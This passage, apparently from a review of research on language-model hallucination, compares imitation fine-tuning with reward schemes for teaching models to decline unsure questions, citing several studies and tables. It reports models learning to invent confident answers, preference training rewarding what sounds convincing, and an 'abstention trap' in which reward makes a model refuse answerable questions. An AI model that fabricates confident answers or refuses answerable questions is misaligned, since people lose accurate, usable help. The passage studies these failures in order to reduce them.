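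Goldberg (2023), a computer scientist, developed Schulman's point into an argument that models need reinforcement learning. He first considered two other reasons. One is that imitation penalises a model for giving a good answer in different words. He found this unconvincing because imitation works well in practice. The other is that negative feedback lets a learner test its own hypotheses, so a careless teacher can't mislead it by leaving out examples. He thought this mattered, but gave more weight to Schulman's point.

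His main argument concerns questions that the model must answer from memory. The people who write the example answers don't know which facts the model has stored. If it has stored the fact, imitating the example teaches it to look the fact up. If it hasn't, it may just memorise that one answer, which does little harm. But developers want the model to generalise from the examples, and in this case that means learning to make up answers. When the model is scored on its own answers, invented ones usually score badly, so it can learn to use what it has stored or decline to answer.

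Whether a model learns to say "I don't know" when it is unsure depends on how answers are scored. If "I don't know" scores as badly as a wrong answer, the model still does better by guessing, so Goldberg suggests a middle score for declining to answer and a strongly negative one for errors. He also warns that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so it may first need some training to imitate examples of it. After that training, the model may say it too often.

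The argument also leaves some room for imitation. Developers could test which questions a model gets right and write "I don't know" as the answer to the rest. This testing requires comparing the model's answers with the truth, so the method also relies on information about which outputs are correct.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested part of this argument on PaLM 2-S, a base model. They asked it each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did little harm early in training, but as the model learned them, it made more mistakes on known facts. After long training on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on the facts it had answered most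 reliably before fine-tuning was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

The researchers then trained the model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". Without this change, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With it, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

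*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same harm, with accuracy on known facts falling by about 15 percentage points, but explains it differently. The researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names like "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew nothing about either kind, so if training on unknown facts teaches a habit of inventing answers, both should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4.

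Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model stores similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can disturb what it has stored about Milan. Forgetting also increased steadily as they made the invented names more like real ones. When they penalized the model for moving away from an earlier copy's output probabilities, it learned the new facts almost as well and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

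This weakens the case that the earlier result confirms Schulman and Goldberg's view. But Kaplan and colleagues count as hallucinations only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas Goldberg is mainly concerned with questions it could never answer. Kang and colleagues (2024), whom Gekhman and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. They found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers that their training examples gave to unfamiliar questions. If those answers state specific facts, the model tends to do the same, and if they are "I don't know", it tends to decline.

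### Rewarding a model for declining

The update formula, pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄), determines the effect of a reward for declining. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.1, a wrong one with probability 0.5 and "I don't know" with probability 0.4. The table compares a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else with a three-way reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for the wrong answer.

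| Output | Probability | Update from right-or-wrong reward | Update from three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| "I don't know" | 0.4 | −0.04 | +0.16 |

The first reward makes declining less likely, and the second makes it more likely. Under the three-way reward, the mean reward r̄ is the probability of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. Declining earns 0, so the score for declining rises whenever the model is wrong more often than right. A penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule sets the same threshold of one half.

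Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two rewards on four collections of factual questions. The table gives average percentages for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answering from memory. For fine-tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each question and assigned "I don't know" as the answer to those the model never got right.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
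| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, or "I don't know" | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers, or "I don't know" | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

As Goldberg predicted, imitating correct answers made the model answer everything and get more wrong. The right-or-wrong reward, which gave "I don't know" the same score as an error, had the same effect. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered right answers by about one percentage point. Fine-tuning on correct answers or "I don't know" also reduced errors, but it lowered right answers far more. When the right answers came from the model itself, fine-tuning barely changed the number of right answers and slightly increased errors. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the three-way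 reward reduced wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers fell by about four points, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Reward can also make a model decline to answer too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many batches of answers to a question contain only errors and refusals. Refusals always score above average in those batches, so the model may stop trying to answer before it finds correct answers it could have given. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the size of the refusal reward directly controls the trade-off between giving more right answers and giving fewer false ones.

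### Recalling facts the model already has

The right-or-wrong reward raised the share of questions answered correctly from memory by 4.6 percentage points in Llama and 5.9 in Qwen. Some of this gain must come from guessing, because the trained models almost never declined to answer. Before training, Llama declined 14.8% of the questions. Getting 31% of those right would account for its whole gain, which is possible because it was right on 38% of the questions it did answer. Guessing is less likely to explain Qwen's whole gain, because Qwen would have needed to get about 39% of its declined questions right, and it was right on only 27% of those it answered before training. The reward therefore probably improved recall somewhat, but this is an indirect inference from one set of experiments.

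Positive examples can also improve recall. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their model on facts it always got right and another on facts it got right only some of the time. On new questions of the second kind, the first copy scored 60.1% and the second scored 69.9%. Kaplan and colleagues also cite recent studies in which models failed to produce facts they had stored, and in which written reasoning sometimes helped them produce those facts.

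Reward helped more when the model didn't have to remember the answer. Wei and colleagues repeated their test with retrieved documents in the prompt, and the right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's right answers by 14.5 points, from 37.7% to 52.2%, and Qwen's by 9.3 points. Finding an answer in a document is a skill that carries over to new questions, so one would expect reward to improve it.

### Rewarding what people find convincing

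All of these rewards compare the model's answer with a known correct one. Commercial models also learn from human preferences, and Schulman acknowledged that this kind of training rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Raters may lack the information to check a claim, and a long answer can contain one error among many true statements. Ranking two answers also doesn't show how much better one is, so it is a poor guide to when the model should express doubt. *TIAR* (2026) likewise describes preference training as making answers sound confident at the expense of accuracy.

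Preference training has had mixed effects on factual accuracy. When Llama answered from memory in Wei and colleagues' test, the training reduced its right answers from 32.1% to 20.7% and raised its wrong ones from 53.1% to 57.8%. When the prompt included documents, the training raised right answers from 37.7% to 42.9% and lowered wrong ones from 54.1% to 49.6%. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can recognise many of these as false, but they are unlikely to know a stranger's birthday. They may therefore prefer an answer that gives an exact date to one that admits ignorance.

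Goldberg suggested replacing the rater with a second model that compares each answer with one written by a person. The second model only has to check whether the two texts agree, which is easier than checking whether a claim is true. But a person still has to find the correct answer, such as a birthday, and write it down.
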